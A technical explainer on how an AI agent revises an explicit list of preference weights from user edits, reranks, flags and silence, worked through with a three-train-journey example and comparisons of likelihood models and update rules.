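# Updating an AI Agent's Explicit Preference Estimate from Human Corrections

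## What an explicit preference estimate is and what a correction does to it

An explicit preference estimate is an AI agent's readable record of what a person wants. The agent consults it when choosing something for that person and revises it when the person corrects the choice. The simplest kind is a short list of numerical weights, each on one feature of the options. An agent that books travel might have weights for low fares, speed and avoiding changes. Recommender systems and robots used such estimates before language models did. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle in assistants built on large language models, where the agent acts on its understanding of the user and refines that understanding based on the user's reactions.

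### The correction loop

The agent uses a feature map, φ, to describe each option as a set of numbers called features. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get the option's estimated utility, ŵ·φ. Here ŵ is the agent's current estimate of the user's preference vector, the list of weights. The agent never sees the true vector, w*. It shows the user the option with the highest estimated utility, or a list with that option on top, and the user accepts or corrects the result. The agent then revises ŵ and uses it to score the next set of options.

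*Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) presents this loop as a general model of how people and software cooperate. The user can recognise a better result but cannot search through every possible one, while the system can search but has no access to the user's utility function. A correction therefore only has to improve on what the system showed, and need not be the best option. Someone who rents film B after a service recommended film A probably likes B better, though the catalogue may contain a film they haven't seen listed and would like even more.

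Corrections come as edits, reranks and flags. In an edit, the person changes the output into a version they like better, for instance by swapping one leg of a proposed trip for a later train. In a rerank, the person reorders the options that the agent listed. In a flag, the person marks an output as wrong without supplying a replacement. An edit or a rerank gives the agent two outputs to compare, and the feature difference, Δ, summarizes the comparison. Δ is the features of the corrected output minus those of the agent's output. A flag gives the agent only its own rejected output, so it can't compute Δ.

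### Three train journeys

Suppose an assistant ranks train journeys by how cheap, quick and direct they are, each scored from 0 to 1. Its estimate of the user's preferences is ŵ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which describes someone who cares mostly about the fare. The user's true weights are w* = (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). The assistant can't see w*, but the reader can use it to check the result of any update rule.

| Journey | Cheap | Quick | Direct | Score under ŵ | Worth under w* |
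|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

The assistant lists A, B, C, and the user moves B above A. The feature difference between B and A is Δ = (-0.4, 0.3, 1.0). B costs more, but it is faster and spares the user a change of trains. This difference is worth -0.05 under ŵ, so the assistant ranked A first, but it is worth +0.44 under w*. An update rule should shift ŵ towards weights that make ŵ·Δ positive, and a small shift would be enough here.

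The 0.44 is also the regret of showing A. Regret is how much utility the user loses, by their true preferences, when the agent shows its own choice instead of the best one. Shivaswamy and Joachims average it over all rounds and judge a learning rule by how fast the average falls, although the agent can never compute it. Regret measures the agent's choices, not its weights. An assistant that moved to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) would put B first and incur no regret on these journeys, even though it still gave directness less than half its true weight. An assistant that put C first would incur a regret of only 0.03.

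### Explicit and implicit preferences

Many systems that adapt to people hold no such list. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual platform profile as hidden in embeddings (long strings of numbers that stand for a user or an item) and neural-network parameters. A "less of this" button acts on that profile only indirectly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to fit language models to human tastes, does not even separate one person from another. It trains a single reward model on everyone's comparisons, as *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) points out. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (2025) instead writes one user's preferences directly into a model's parameters, arguing that the model will then apply them consistently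 through a long conversation.

Preferences absorbed into parameters in any of these ways are implicit. They affect what the system does, but nobody can point to the number for "direct trains" and change it. (The words have a second use in this literature. Xu and colleagues call a preference explicit when the user has stated it and implicit when the system has inferred it from behaviour. In the sense that matters here, ŵ is explicit even if the agent inferred every weight from reranks, because the question is how the agent stores the preference.)

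A person can read, edit and reset an explicit estimate, though some systems allow only some of these operations. In *PREFER*, Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026) describe a system that summarises product reviews. It keeps a weight for each of a small set of topics, scores review sentences by ŵ·φ and leaves the language model that writes the summary unchanged. Because software discovered the topics, they tested whether people could understand them. The 61 participants matched sentences to topic labels correctly 85.1% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that also stores user vectors outside a frozen language model, one that persists and one that returns to zero at the start of each session. A developer can reset either vector, but reading them is hard because their 256 coordinates come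 from a statistical compression of text embeddings and have no names.

The closest evidence on how much an explicit estimate helps an agent choose well comes from a flight-booking task much like the train example. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, simulated 624 users with hidden preferences over departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user wanted. A program with an explicit probability distribution over the users' weights picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B, a small open language model, was right 37% of the time after one round and no more often after five, while guessing gives 33%. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap doesn't show how current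 ones would perform. A second finding, more relevant to design, is that recommendations computed from the language models' ratings of the user's preferences, on a scale of 1 to 5, were generally more accurate than recommendations the models gave directly.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that Qiu and colleagues had fine-tuned on this task. They used probes, simple functions fitted to a network's internal activity, to estimate what each model had inferred about the user. The probes recovered approximate preferences, but the accuracy of those preferences did not predict how closely the model's recommendations followed the ideal ones. Attempts to insert a different preference into the activity only partly worked. This problem does not arise with ŵ, because a reviewer reads the same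 numbers that the agent uses for scoring.

There is also a case against explicit weights. Gemma reached 76% after Qiu and colleagues trained it to imitate the explicit program. When they replaced simulated users with 500 human participants, the models trained this way did better than the program, because people's choices did not always match their stated preferences. That result may count against the program's assumptions more than against explicit weights, since the program treated each choice as either compatible or incompatible with a given set of preferences, which left little room for mistakes. A harder objection to answer is that somebody has to supply the features. Qiu and colleagues judged it too difficult to build an explicit counterpart for their web-shopping task, where people's possible wants are many and hard to specify. Liu and colleagues add that flat, legible labels are often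 too coarse for exceptions and time limits, and that a profile its owner can read easily may also expose more about that person to others. Explicit weights suit a domain like train journeys, where a few features cover most of what people care about.

### Why corrections settle only the ratios between weights

Multiplying every weight in ŵ by ten changes the scores of the three journeys to 6.3, 5.8 and 4.9 but does not change their order. The same holds for any positive number λ, because (λŵ)·φ = λ(ŵ·φ), which multiplies every score by the same factor. The weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (6, 3, 1) are therefore consistent with exactly the same reranks. Researchers remove this ambiguity by convention. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) requires non-negative weights that sum to one, as ŵ and w* do in the train example. *A Framework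 for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) instead fixes the length of the vector, so that only its direction can vary. Under either convention, three weights contain only two unknowns.

A weight has meaning only relative to the other weights. Under ŵ the ratio of direct to cheap is 0.1 to 0.6, so the user would pay up to a sixth of the fare scale more to avoid a change. Under w* it is 0.5 to 0.3, so the user would choose the most expensive direct train over the cheapest one with a change if both were equally quick. If "direct" rises from 0.1 to 0.2, a reviewer can't tell whether the preferences changed without checking whether the other two weights also doubled. Similarly, a larger weight on price in one user's vector doesn't mean that this user cares more about money than another user does.

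The size of the vector can still matter in models that allow for error. Shenfeld and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one output to another is σ(w·Δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. With w*, the chance that the user ranks B above A is 61%. Doubling all three weights raises it to 71%. The larger vector describes a person who has the same preferences but chooses more consistently.

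A comparison between two options gives no information about a feature if both have the same value for it. B and C are both direct, so C minus B is (-0.3, 0.3, 0), with a zero for directness. If the user swapped B and C, the assistant would have evidence that speed outweighs price but would learn nothing about how much the user minds changing trains.

### What one correction leaves open

If the user meant what they did, moving B above A implies that

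-0.4w₁ + 0.3w₂ + 1.0w₃ > 0,

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the true weights on cheap, quick and direct. That is one inequality on three unknowns. Geometrically, it cuts the space of weight vectors in two with a flat plane and keeps one side, which *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) calls a half-space of feasible weights. For non-negative weights that sum to one, the inequality simplifies: the weight on cheap may exceed the weight on direct by no more than about 0.43. In ŵ the gap is 0.5, so the old estimate falls on the wrong side. So do about 16% of all possible weightings, and the other 84% survive. Among the survivors is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the vector of someone in a hurry, for whom C would be the best train of the three. The assistant has good reason to abandon its estimate and little guidance on what to put in its place.

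Some update rules pick one new vector anyway, while others keep a probability distribution over possible vectors. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that a single point without a measure of uncertainty makes personalisation unreliable. The distribution before a correction is the prior, and the distribution after it is the posterior. The likelihood is the probability of the observed correction if the user had a given preference vector. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

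Suppose there are only two candidates, ŵ and w*, which start out equally probable, and that people order a pair correctly nine times out of ten. After the user moves B above A, w* has a probability of 90% and ŵ has 10%. If the user later moves A back above B, the two are equally probable again. If the assistant had assumed that people never err, the first move would have reduced ŵ's probability to zero, and no later correction could have raised it.

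Human corrections are sometimes wrong. Shivaswamy and Joachims studied 16 students who used Google to answer ten questions. They treated each student's clicks as a correction, moving the clicked results to the top of the list, and five assessors judged how relevant the results were. The corrected ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, and most of the rest involved no change of order. So among the corrections that made a difference, roughly one in seven made the ranking worse. Clicks are a weaker signal than a deliberate rerank, so the rate for train journeys could well be lower. But the assistant would have received the same Δ if the user had reranked the journeys by accident.

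## Turning edits, reranks and flags into evidence

To apply Bayes' rule to a correction, an agent needs the correction's likelihood. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) obtain likelihoods for many kinds of human feedback from a single formula. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people tend to choose what serves them best but sometimes make mistakes. To use the formula, a designer has to decide which options the person was choosing among and which output each option stands for. Often the person never saw the options laid out, so the designer is guessing, and a wrong guess distorts what the agent learns.

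If option c leads to an output with features φ(c), a user with weights w chooses it with probability

P(c | w) = exp(βw·φ(c)) / Σ exp(βw·φ(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options, including c. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably the choice follows the weights. At β = 0 every option is equally probable. As β grows, the person almost always picks the best option, and a correction becomes a hard inequality like the one that cut the space of weights in two. Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for the exponential form. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available utility by a certain average amount. Of all the probability distributions that fit this fact, the formula gives the one that assumes the least beyond it, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

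Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight. If the weights sum to one, β alone describes how consistent the user is. The calculations below use β = 5, which means the user of the train assistant ranks B above A 90% of the time. In practice a designer would have to estimate β, which is hard.

### Edits as improvements

For an edit, the smallest plausible set of options contains only the old version and the new one. The formula then reduces to the Bradley-Terry model:

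P(edit | w) = σ(βw·Δ).

This likelihood assumes only that the new version is probably better than the old one.

Suppose the user edits a proposed trip by replacing journey A with journey B. The feature difference is the same as for the earlier rerank. The edit has a probability of 90% under w* and 44% under ŵ, so if the two vectors were equally probable beforehand, w* now has a probability of 67%. The earlier calculation with these two candidates reached 90% because it assumed that people order any pair correctly nine times out of ten, however close the options are. The logistic form takes closeness into account. A user with weights ŵ would have little preference between A and B, so it would not be very surprising if they chose B.

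A designer could instead assume that the user considered every available journey and picked the best. That makes the edit more informative but riskier to interpret. Take the traveller in a hurry, with weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), for whom C is the best train. If the options were only A and B, this traveller would choose B 82% of the time, so the edit barely distinguishes them from the user with weights w*. If C was also an option, they would choose B only 25% of the time, against 51% for w*, which makes the edit about twice as probable under w*. But if the user never noticed C, the agent has mistaken the edit for a rejection of C and counted it as evidence against being in a hurry.

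Effort is another reason why people stop short of the best version. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, studied people who push a robot arm to correct its path. Their likelihood includes a penalty for large changes. With β written in, it is

P(y′ | y, w) ∝ exp(β[w·φ(y′) − λ‖y′ − y‖²]),

where y is the agent's output, y′ is the corrected one, ‖y′ − y‖ is the size of the change and λ sets how much the person minds making it. Suppose that getting from A to C takes twice as large a change as getting from A to B, so that the penalties are 0.4 and 0.1. The probability of choosing B is then 73% under w* and 50% for the traveller in a hurry. The edit still favours w*, but by a factor of only 1.5, because the hurried traveller might have settled for B to save trouble.

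The penalty has this effect only through the other options in the denominator. A moving robot has no time to sum over every path a person might have preferred, so Losey and colleagues approximated the denominator. In their approximation, the penalty became a factor that was the same for every w, so it dropped out of the estimate. The resulting estimate depended on Δ and the starting estimate. This rule is fast to compute, but it no longer allows for effort.

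An edit can also be stronger evidence if it took more effort. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) models an expert who improves a solution step by step and takes a step only if it gains at least κ in utility. An edit of five steps then implies that w·Δ is at least 5κ, rather than just above zero.

### An edit as a preference, a target or a cost

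A user's edit to an agent's text can be read in three ways. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analysed a writing assistant whose user edits its drafts. The assistant can conclude that the edited text is better than the draft (a preference), that it should write texts like the edited one (a target), or that the draft was bad in proportion to how much the user changed (a cost). Misra and colleagues trained a language model's parameters rather than an explicit list of weights, but an agent with explicit weights has to choose among the same readings.

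Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) had already treated edits as preferences in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. Their algorithm, CoRLL, pairs each draft with its edited version and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the pairs. They tested it on positive film reviews, summaries and a general assistant, with models of 124 million to 13 billion parameters. It learned faster than the conventional method, in which the model writes both texts and the person only picks one, even when the feedback was noisy or the improvements were small. Editing has an advantage over picking because an edit can show the model something it wouldn't have written itself.

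Misra and colleagues justify the Bradley-Terry form with an assumption they call the balance equation. It compares how often the user would turn text y into y′ with how often they would turn y′ into y. The ratio must equal the ratio of the two texts' probabilities under an ideal assistant. Someone who shortens long drafts but never extends short ones would break this assumption, and their edits would suggest that shorter is always better. If the assumption holds and the drafts are varied enough, the preference reading can get arbitrarily close to the ideal assistant with enough data, whether each edit was complete or partial.

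Partial edits matter when the assistant treats the edited draft as a target to imitate. It learns quickly if users often edit a draft into its ideal form, because each example shows what to write. But if they usually fix one thing and leave the rest, the assistant imitates the remaining faults too. The proven error bound includes a term for this that more data does not remove.

The cost reading doesn't need the balance equation, and Misra and colleagues expect it to need the least data when cost is a simple function of the output, such as a linear function of a few features. An agent with a short list of weights fits that description fairly well. But the amount of editing is a poor measure of utility. A user who swaps A for B changes one line of an itinerary and gains 0.44, whereas a user who rewrites the covering message may change fifty words and gain almost nothing. Sokolov, Riezler and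 Cohen (2015), in *Coactive Learning for Interactive Machine Translation*, offer a rough check. They fitted utility weights to bring translations close to versions that people had corrected, then picked alternative translations with higher utility by those weights. Of 5,725 of these alternatives, 52% were closer to the human version in edit distance, but 24% were further away.

Misra and colleagues tested the preference and target readings with a language model playing the user, and measured how much editing the trained assistant's drafts still needed, relative to their length. They simulated two users, one who applied all of their preferences in every edit and one who applied only some. With partial edits, the preference reading did better than the target reading on summaries (0.83 against 0.93) and emails (0.34 against 0.45). With thorough edits, the target reading did much better on summaries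 (0.54 against 1.08), but the preference reading did better on emails (0.34 against 0.42). Training on both readings together reduced the score for summaries to 0.21 with thorough edits and 0.36 with partial ones, but helped less with emails. Models trained on preferences tended to repeat text. An agent choosing among train journeys can't make that mistake, so the 1.08 is probably weak evidence about explicit weights. Misra and colleagues did not test the cost reading because it was too hard to implement, and they leave a study with human users to future work.

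For explicit weights, the preference reading is the safest default because it remains valid when an edit is half-finished and requires only Δ, which the agent can already compute. However, its likelihood counts every changed feature as part of what the user wanted, including side effects of the edit.

### Reranks and the pairs inside them

A rerank produces an ordered list, which the Plackett-Luce model treats as a series of choices. The user picks the first item from the whole list, the second from what remains, and so on. The choice formula gives the probability of each pick. For the order B, A, C, the likelihood is the probability of picking B from all three journeys times the probability of picking A over C. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes that with two items, the model is the same as Bradley-Terry.

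Alternatively, the agent can break the list into pairs and apply the Bradley-Terry formula to each. A list of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) extracts six comparisons from one ranking of four items. This lets the agent use the same code for edits and reranks, but the pairs are not independent. If B is above A and A is above C, then B must be above C, and the third pair adds nothing. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) describes this as the method's drawback, since treating the pairs as separate observations discards the dependence among them.

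Suppose the user had sorted the whole list into B, C, A, the order that w* implies. Under the Plackett-Luce model, that order is 4.0 times as probable under w* as under ŵ. Multiplying the likelihoods of the three pairs instead gives a ratio of 4.8, which overstates the evidence. The overstatement is small here, but a ranking of ten items yields 45 pairs from only nine choices. An agent that keeps a probability distribution over weights would become too confident if it multiplied the pair likelihoods.

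Breaking a ranking into pairs at least preserves the odds between any two items. Under the Plackett-Luce model, those odds do not depend on what else is on the list. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) relies on this property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, to estimate the model from pairs. People's choices do not always follow it. If the assistant added a train almost identical to B, leaving five minutes later, the new train would probably take most of its support from B. The model predicts that A and B would lose the same fraction of their support.

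A more serious mistake is to assume that the user endorsed the whole list. The user of the train assistant moved B above A and left C at the bottom, where the assistant had put it. There are at least three ways to interpret that one move:

| What the agent concludes | Probability under w* | Probability under ŵ | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is better than A | 0.90 | 0.44 | 2.1 to 1 for w* |
| B is the best of the three | 0.51 | 0.34 | 1.5 to 1 for w* |
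| The user wants the order B, A, C | 0.06 | 0.23 | 4.0 to 1 for ŵ |

The evidence in the last row points the wrong way. By the user's true weights, C is worth 0.74 and A only 0.33, so a user who cared about the rest of the list would have moved C up as well. This user fixed only the top and left A above C. An agent that reads the result as a complete ranking treats that order as strong evidence for the estimate the user has just corrected.

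It is therefore safer to count only the pairs that the user reversed. Dragging an item from fifth place to second reverses three pairs. These are not independent, because they all involve the same item, and a user who misread its price would get all three wrong. Standard software can handle such incomplete evidence. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) describes a package that fits Plackett-Luce models to rankings of only some of the items and allows ties.

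Clicks are a kind of unintended rerank. In Shivaswamy and Joachims's web-search study, students often needed several searches to answer one question. The inferred ranking placed every result clicked in any of those searches at the top of the first list. Most of these inferred rankings improved on the original. When a student had clicked only the top result or nothing, the order stayed the same, and a learner can recognise and ignore such cases.

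About a third of the students saw Google's top ten results in reverse order, and another third saw the top two swapped. The inferred rankings were still reliable improvements, even though people also tend to click a result just because it is near the top. However, the study scored whole lists, with more credit for relevant results near the top. It supports treating clicked results as better than what the system had put first, but not treating every pair in the new list as a preference.

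### Flags, which name no alternative

When the user flags journey A as wrong, the agent knows only that A fell short of something. A threshold likelihood expresses this directly:

P(flag | w) = σ(β(τ − w·φ(A))),

where τ is the utility that an output needs in order to be acceptable. The further A falls below τ, the more probable the flag.

If τ is fixed, lowering A's score makes the flag more probable. The score falls fastest when ŵ moves along -φ(A) = (-0.9, -0.3, 0). This reduces the weights on "cheap" and "quick", the only features on which A scores above zero. The weight on "direct" doesn't change, although A's change of trains probably caused the complaint. With a step size of 0.2, ŵ becomes (0.42, 0.24, 0.1). Rescaling the weights to sum to one raises "direct" from 0.10 to 0.13, but only because the other weights fell.

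The result also depends on which end of a feature's scale the designer called zero, and an update should not depend on that arbitrary choice. If the designer had recorded "needs a change" instead of "direct", A would score 1 on that feature rather than 0, and the same flag would have greatly changed the weight that needed correcting.

Jeon and colleagues' formula explains what went wrong. They treat switching off a robot as a choice between letting it carry on and having it stop. For the train assistant, the equivalent would be a choice between A and no journey. If "no journey" has zeros for all its features, the feature difference is exactly -φ(A). An agent that moves its weights in that direction is assuming that the user would rather stay at home than take A.

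For praise and punishment, Jeon and colleagues use a different comparison. Experiments have found that people judge a robot against what they expected of it, so a punishment means that the expected behaviour was better than the actual behaviour. The agent doesn't know what the user expected, but the other journeys are a reasonable stand-in. The mean of B and C is (0.35, 0.75, 1.0), and subtracting A gives

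(-0.55, 0.45, 1.0).

Now "direct" has the largest entry. This is equivalent to setting τ in the threshold formula to the average utility of the alternatives, so τ changes with w. The flag then has a probability of 89% under w* and 38% under ŵ. A step of 0.2 along this difference moves ŵ to (0.49, 0.39, 0.30), which ranks B first. The result is the same whether the designer recorded "direct" or "needs a change".

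The mean is only a guess at what the user was comparing A with. If the list contained several absurd journeys, almost anything would beat the average, and a flag on a decent journey would seem inexplicable. Comparing A with only the next one or two journeys on the list would avoid this. If the user flagged A because it was on the wrong day, no comparison would help, because the features don't include the date.

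A flag is also harder to interpret when the user could have reranked instead. Someone who wanted B, and saw it one line below A, could have dragged it up. If they flagged A instead, they might have thought that none of the journeys was any good, in which case comparing A with B and C teaches the agent the wrong thing. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between kinds of feedback a meta-choice. The usual way to combine separate corrections is to multiply their likelihoods, which ignores the meta-choice because it assumes that each correction depends only on the weights.

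In one experiment, simulated people could either correct an agent's path across a grid or switch the agent off. When every possible correction led through lava, a person who cared about the lava switched the agent off. A learner that considered that the person could have corrected the path instead became more certain that lava was bad, and its later choices incurred less regret. But when the simulated people picked the kind of feedback at random, a learner that assumed they had a reason for their choice did worse than one that ignored which kind they picked. Many users of a real assistant probably press whichever button they noticed first. Unless the interface makes flagging and reranking equally easy, it is better not to treat the choice between them as evidence.

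### Silence

Most outputs get no correction. If the user sees the list A, B, C and does nothing, they may have approved of it, paid no attention, or found a correction too much trouble, and each explanation has its own likelihood.

If silence means approval, the user chose A from the three journeys, and the choice formula applies unchanged. If silence means inattention, it is equally probable whatever the user's weights are, so the agent learns nothing from it. If silence means that correcting A was too much trouble, the agent can use the minimum gain κ from Goetschalckx and colleagues. A softened version of their rule gives silence a likelihood of σ(β(κ − g)), where g is the advantage of the best alternative over A under the candidate weights. The table uses κ = 0.3.

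| Why the user did nothing | Probability of silence under w* | Under ŵ | Evidence for ŵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved of A as the best | 0.06 | 0.44 | 7.8 to 1 |
| Did not look | the same for every w | the same for every w | none |
| Too much trouble to correct | 0.33 | 0.85 | 2.6 to 1 |

If the assistant reads silence as approval, one silent round would outweigh two reranks of B above A, and a third rerank would be needed to cancel it. This reading is also biased towards the agent's current estimate. The assistant showed A first because ŵ favours A, so every silence it reads as approval reinforces ŵ.

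Existing methods differ, sometimes implicitly, in what they infer when a person accepts an output unchanged. Goetschalckx and colleagues leave the weights alone when the expert accepts a solution, which is equivalent to the constant likelihood. Misra and colleagues record an untouched draft as an edit with zero cost. If that edit is treated as a preference pair, it has no effect because the two texts are identical. If it is treated as a target, the assistant learns to imitate its own draft, and if it is treated as a cost, the assistant learns that the draft was perfect.

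An agent that can't tell which explanation for the silence is right can average their likelihoods, weighted by how probable each is. If users fail to look half the time and otherwise choose from the full list, the likelihood of silence is 0.5 plus half the approval probability. This is 0.53 under w* and 0.72 under ŵ, so the likelihood ratio favoring ŵ falls to 1.4 to 1. It is better for the agent to check whether the user opened the list. The approval likelihood applies if the user opened it and booked A, but ŵ should stay unchanged if the list expired unopened.

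## Update rules that keep a single best estimate

The simplest way to act on a correction is to replace the list of weights ŵ with a new one computed from the old ŵ and Δ, and store nothing else. Four rules of this kind cover most of the choices a designer faces. Three move ŵ in the direction of Δ and differ only in how far they move it. The fourth multiplies each weight by a factor, so it moves ŵ in a different direction.

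In the train example, the user moves B above A, so Δ = (-0.4, 0.3, 1.0), and the old estimate is ŵ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Suppose a rule changes the estimate to ŵ + sΔ. B passes A once s exceeds 0.04, and smaller steps leave the list unchanged. C passes A when s reaches about 0.096. At about 0.43 it also passes B and comes first, which the user never asked for.

### Adding the feature difference

The additive rule is

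ŵ ← ŵ + ηΔ,

where η is the step size. With η = 0.1 the new estimate is (0.56, 0.33, 0.20). The weight on "direct" doubles, because directness is the largest difference between the two trains. The journeys now score 0.603 (A), 0.678 (B) and 0.609 (C), so B comes first, as the user wanted.

C now also ranks above A, although the user said nothing about C. C shares B's main advantages over A, so any step that raises B relative to A also raises C. The change is right here because the user does prefer C to A. This generalisation is the reason for learning weights instead of storing a list of preferred trains, but it also means that a mistaken correction can affect options the user never looked at.

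Shivaswamy and Joachims call the additive rule the preference perceptron, after a classification algorithm from the 1950s. Their version starts with every weight at zero and adds each Δ in full, with no step size. Because the weights start at zero, a step size would multiply them all by the same number, which wouldn't change any ranking. The step size η matters for an assistant that starts from an estimate like ŵ, because it determines how many corrections it takes to outweigh that estimate. With η = 1, a single rerank gives (0.2, 0.6, 1.1) and puts C first.

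The new weights sum to 1.09. Rescaling them to sum to one gives (0.51, 0.30, 0.18) and doesn't change the ranking, but the next correction then has slightly more effect because it acts on smaller numbers. Without rescaling, the weights usually grow as corrections accumulate, and each new correction changes their ratios less. The additive rule can also make a weight negative. Sixteen steps along this Δ would make the assistant prefer expensive trains. If a negative weight makes no sense for a feature, the designer has to stop that weight at zero.

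Sometimes the user picks one option from a set instead of improving on the first. Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2017), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces*, adapt the additive rule to this case by setting Δ to the chosen option's features minus the average features of the others. If the user picks B from the three trains, Δ is (-0.05, 0, 0.5), and a step of 0.1 gives (0.595, 0.30, 0.15). These weights put B just ahead of A. C is also direct, so the choice of B over C gives no reason to raise the weight on directness. Dragone and colleagues recommend choices over edits when the options must satisfy so many constraints that a user would struggle to produce a valid improvement, as might happen when planning a trip with four connections.

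### Multiplying the weights

The multiplicative rule, which Shivaswamy and Joachims call the exponentiated preference perceptron, updates each weight separately:

ŵᵢ ← ŵᵢ exp(ηΔᵢ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the new weights sum to one. With η = 0.5, the factors are 0.82 for "cheap", 1.16 for "quick" and 1.65 for "direct". After normalising, the estimate is (0.489, 0.347, 0.164). The order is again B, C, A. The step size is larger than in the additive example because each change is now a proportion of the weight's current value.

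This rule keeps every weight positive and their sum at one, without clipping or rescaling. But a small weight grows slowly. If the weight on "direct" had started at 0.01, this correction would have raised it to about 0.016, whereas an additive step of 0.1 would have raised it to 0.11. A weight that starts at zero stays at zero, however many corrections the user makes. Shivaswamy and Joachims avoid this by starting with equal weights on all features.

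Some people have the opposite preference, such as a traveller who likes a break between trains. To allow for this, Shivaswamy and Joachims include each feature twice, once with its sign reversed. The estimated preference for each feature is then the difference between two positive weights.

### Scaling the step by surprise

The logistic rule starts from the Bradley-Terry likelihood, σ(βw·Δ), and moves ŵ in the direction that raises the logarithm of that likelihood fastest:

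ŵ ← ŵ + η(1 − p)Δ, where p = σ(βŵ·Δ).

Here p is the probability of the correction under the old estimate. (Differentiating also produces a factor of β, which η absorbs.) Under ŵ, the probability of moving B above A was 44%, so with η = 0.1 and β = 5 the step is 0.056. The result is (0.578, 0.317, 0.156). B moves to the top by a small margin, and A stays ahead of C.

The step shrinks towards zero as p approaches one. But if the agent shows its highest-scoring option first, any correction goes against the current estimate, so p can't be more than a half. The logistic step is then between half the additive step and the full step, and it is close to the full step when the estimate made the correction very unlikely. If A had led B by 0.5 points instead of 0.05, p would have been 8% and the step 0.092.

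The shrinking of the logistic rule's steps matters more when the agent learns from comparisons that its current ranking already gets right, for instance when it replays stored corrections several times. Suppose the assistant processes the move of B above A ten times. The additive rule changes the estimate by a total of 1.0 and puts C first. The logistic rule's steps fall from 0.056 to 0.017, for a total of about 0.31, and B stays first. The rules differ in the same way if ten identical corrections arrive before the assistant makes any update.

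### Making the smallest sufficient change

*Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms* (Crammer, Dekel and colleagues, 2006) presents a rule designed for classification, but it also applies here if each Δ is treated as an example that should receive a positive score. The agent chooses the estimate closest to ŵ for which the corrected option scores higher by at least a margin m. If ŵ already meets this condition, nothing changes (the "passive" part). Otherwise, the estimate moves just far enough to meet it (the "aggressive" part).

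The shortest route is along Δ, because movement in any perpendicular direction adds distance without improving ŵ·Δ. A step of size τ raises ŵ·Δ by τ‖Δ‖², where ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Δ. The required step is therefore

τ = (m − ŵ·Δ) / ‖Δ‖².

In the example, ŵ·Δ is -0.05 and ‖Δ‖² is 1.25. With a margin of 0.1, τ = 0.15/1.25 = 0.12. The new estimate is (0.552, 0.336, 0.22), under which B scores exactly 0.1 higher than A.

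The margin has to match the scale of the weights. Crammer and colleagues use a margin of 1, which they admit is rather arbitrary. Their weights start at zero and can grow as large as that margin requires. For weights that sum to about one, a margin of 1 would require a step of 0.84, which would put C first.

Dividing by ‖Δ‖² makes the rule sensitive to the user's mistakes about similar options. B and C are nearly equally good under w*, and a user with β = 5 would put C above B 46% of the time. Suppose the user does so while the assistant still has its original estimate. The feature difference, C minus B, is (-0.3, 0.3, 0), so ‖Δ‖² is only 0.18 and τ is 1.06. The estimate jumps to (0.283, 0.617, 0.1), which describes someone in a hurry. An additive update with step size 0.1 would have given (0.57, 0.33, 0.1).

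Crammer and colleagues warn that one mislabelled example can cause several later errors in this way, and offer two remedies. One is to cap τ. A cap of 0.12 would not affect the move of B above A but would limit the second correction to (0.564, 0.336, 0.1). The other is to add a constant to ‖Δ‖², which shrinks every step, especially when the options are similar. With either remedy, a correction is no longer guaranteed to take effect immediately. With the cap, for example, C would still be below B after the user had moved it up.

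| Rule | Settings | New estimate | "Direct" relative to "cheap" | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (old estimate) | | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) | 0.17 | A, B, C |
| Additive | η = 0.1 | (0.560, 0.330, 0.200) | 0.36 | B, C, A |
| Multiplicative | η = 0.5 | (0.489, 0.347, 0.164) | 0.34 | B, C, A |
| Logistic | η = 0.1, β = 5 | (0.578, 0.317, 0.156) | 0.27 | B, A, C |
| Passive-aggressive | margin 0.1 | (0.552, 0.336, 0.220) | 0.40 | B, C, A |

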